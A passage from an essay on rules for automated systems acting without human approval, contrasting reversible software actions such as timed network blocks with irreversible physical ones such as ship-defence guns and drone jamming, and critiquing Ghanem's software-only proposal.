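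A time limit is also less useful on a gun than on a block on network traffic, because the user's connection comes back when the block expires, while the damage to an aircraft that has been hit can't be undone. The closest physical equivalent to blocking traffic is probably jamming a drone's radio link, and even that can make the drone crash on someone.

Ghanem limits his proposal to software and says that systems with physical effects need separate treatment, because their actions often can't be undone. His rule, if applied unchanged to missile defence, would stop a ship's gun from ever firing by itself, since no interception is reversible and there is no time to ask a person. That would be too strict, because the damage from a missile hitting the ship is irreversible too. The limits for physical weapons have to depend on what the weapon might hit by mistake and whether a person has time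 to prevent it.
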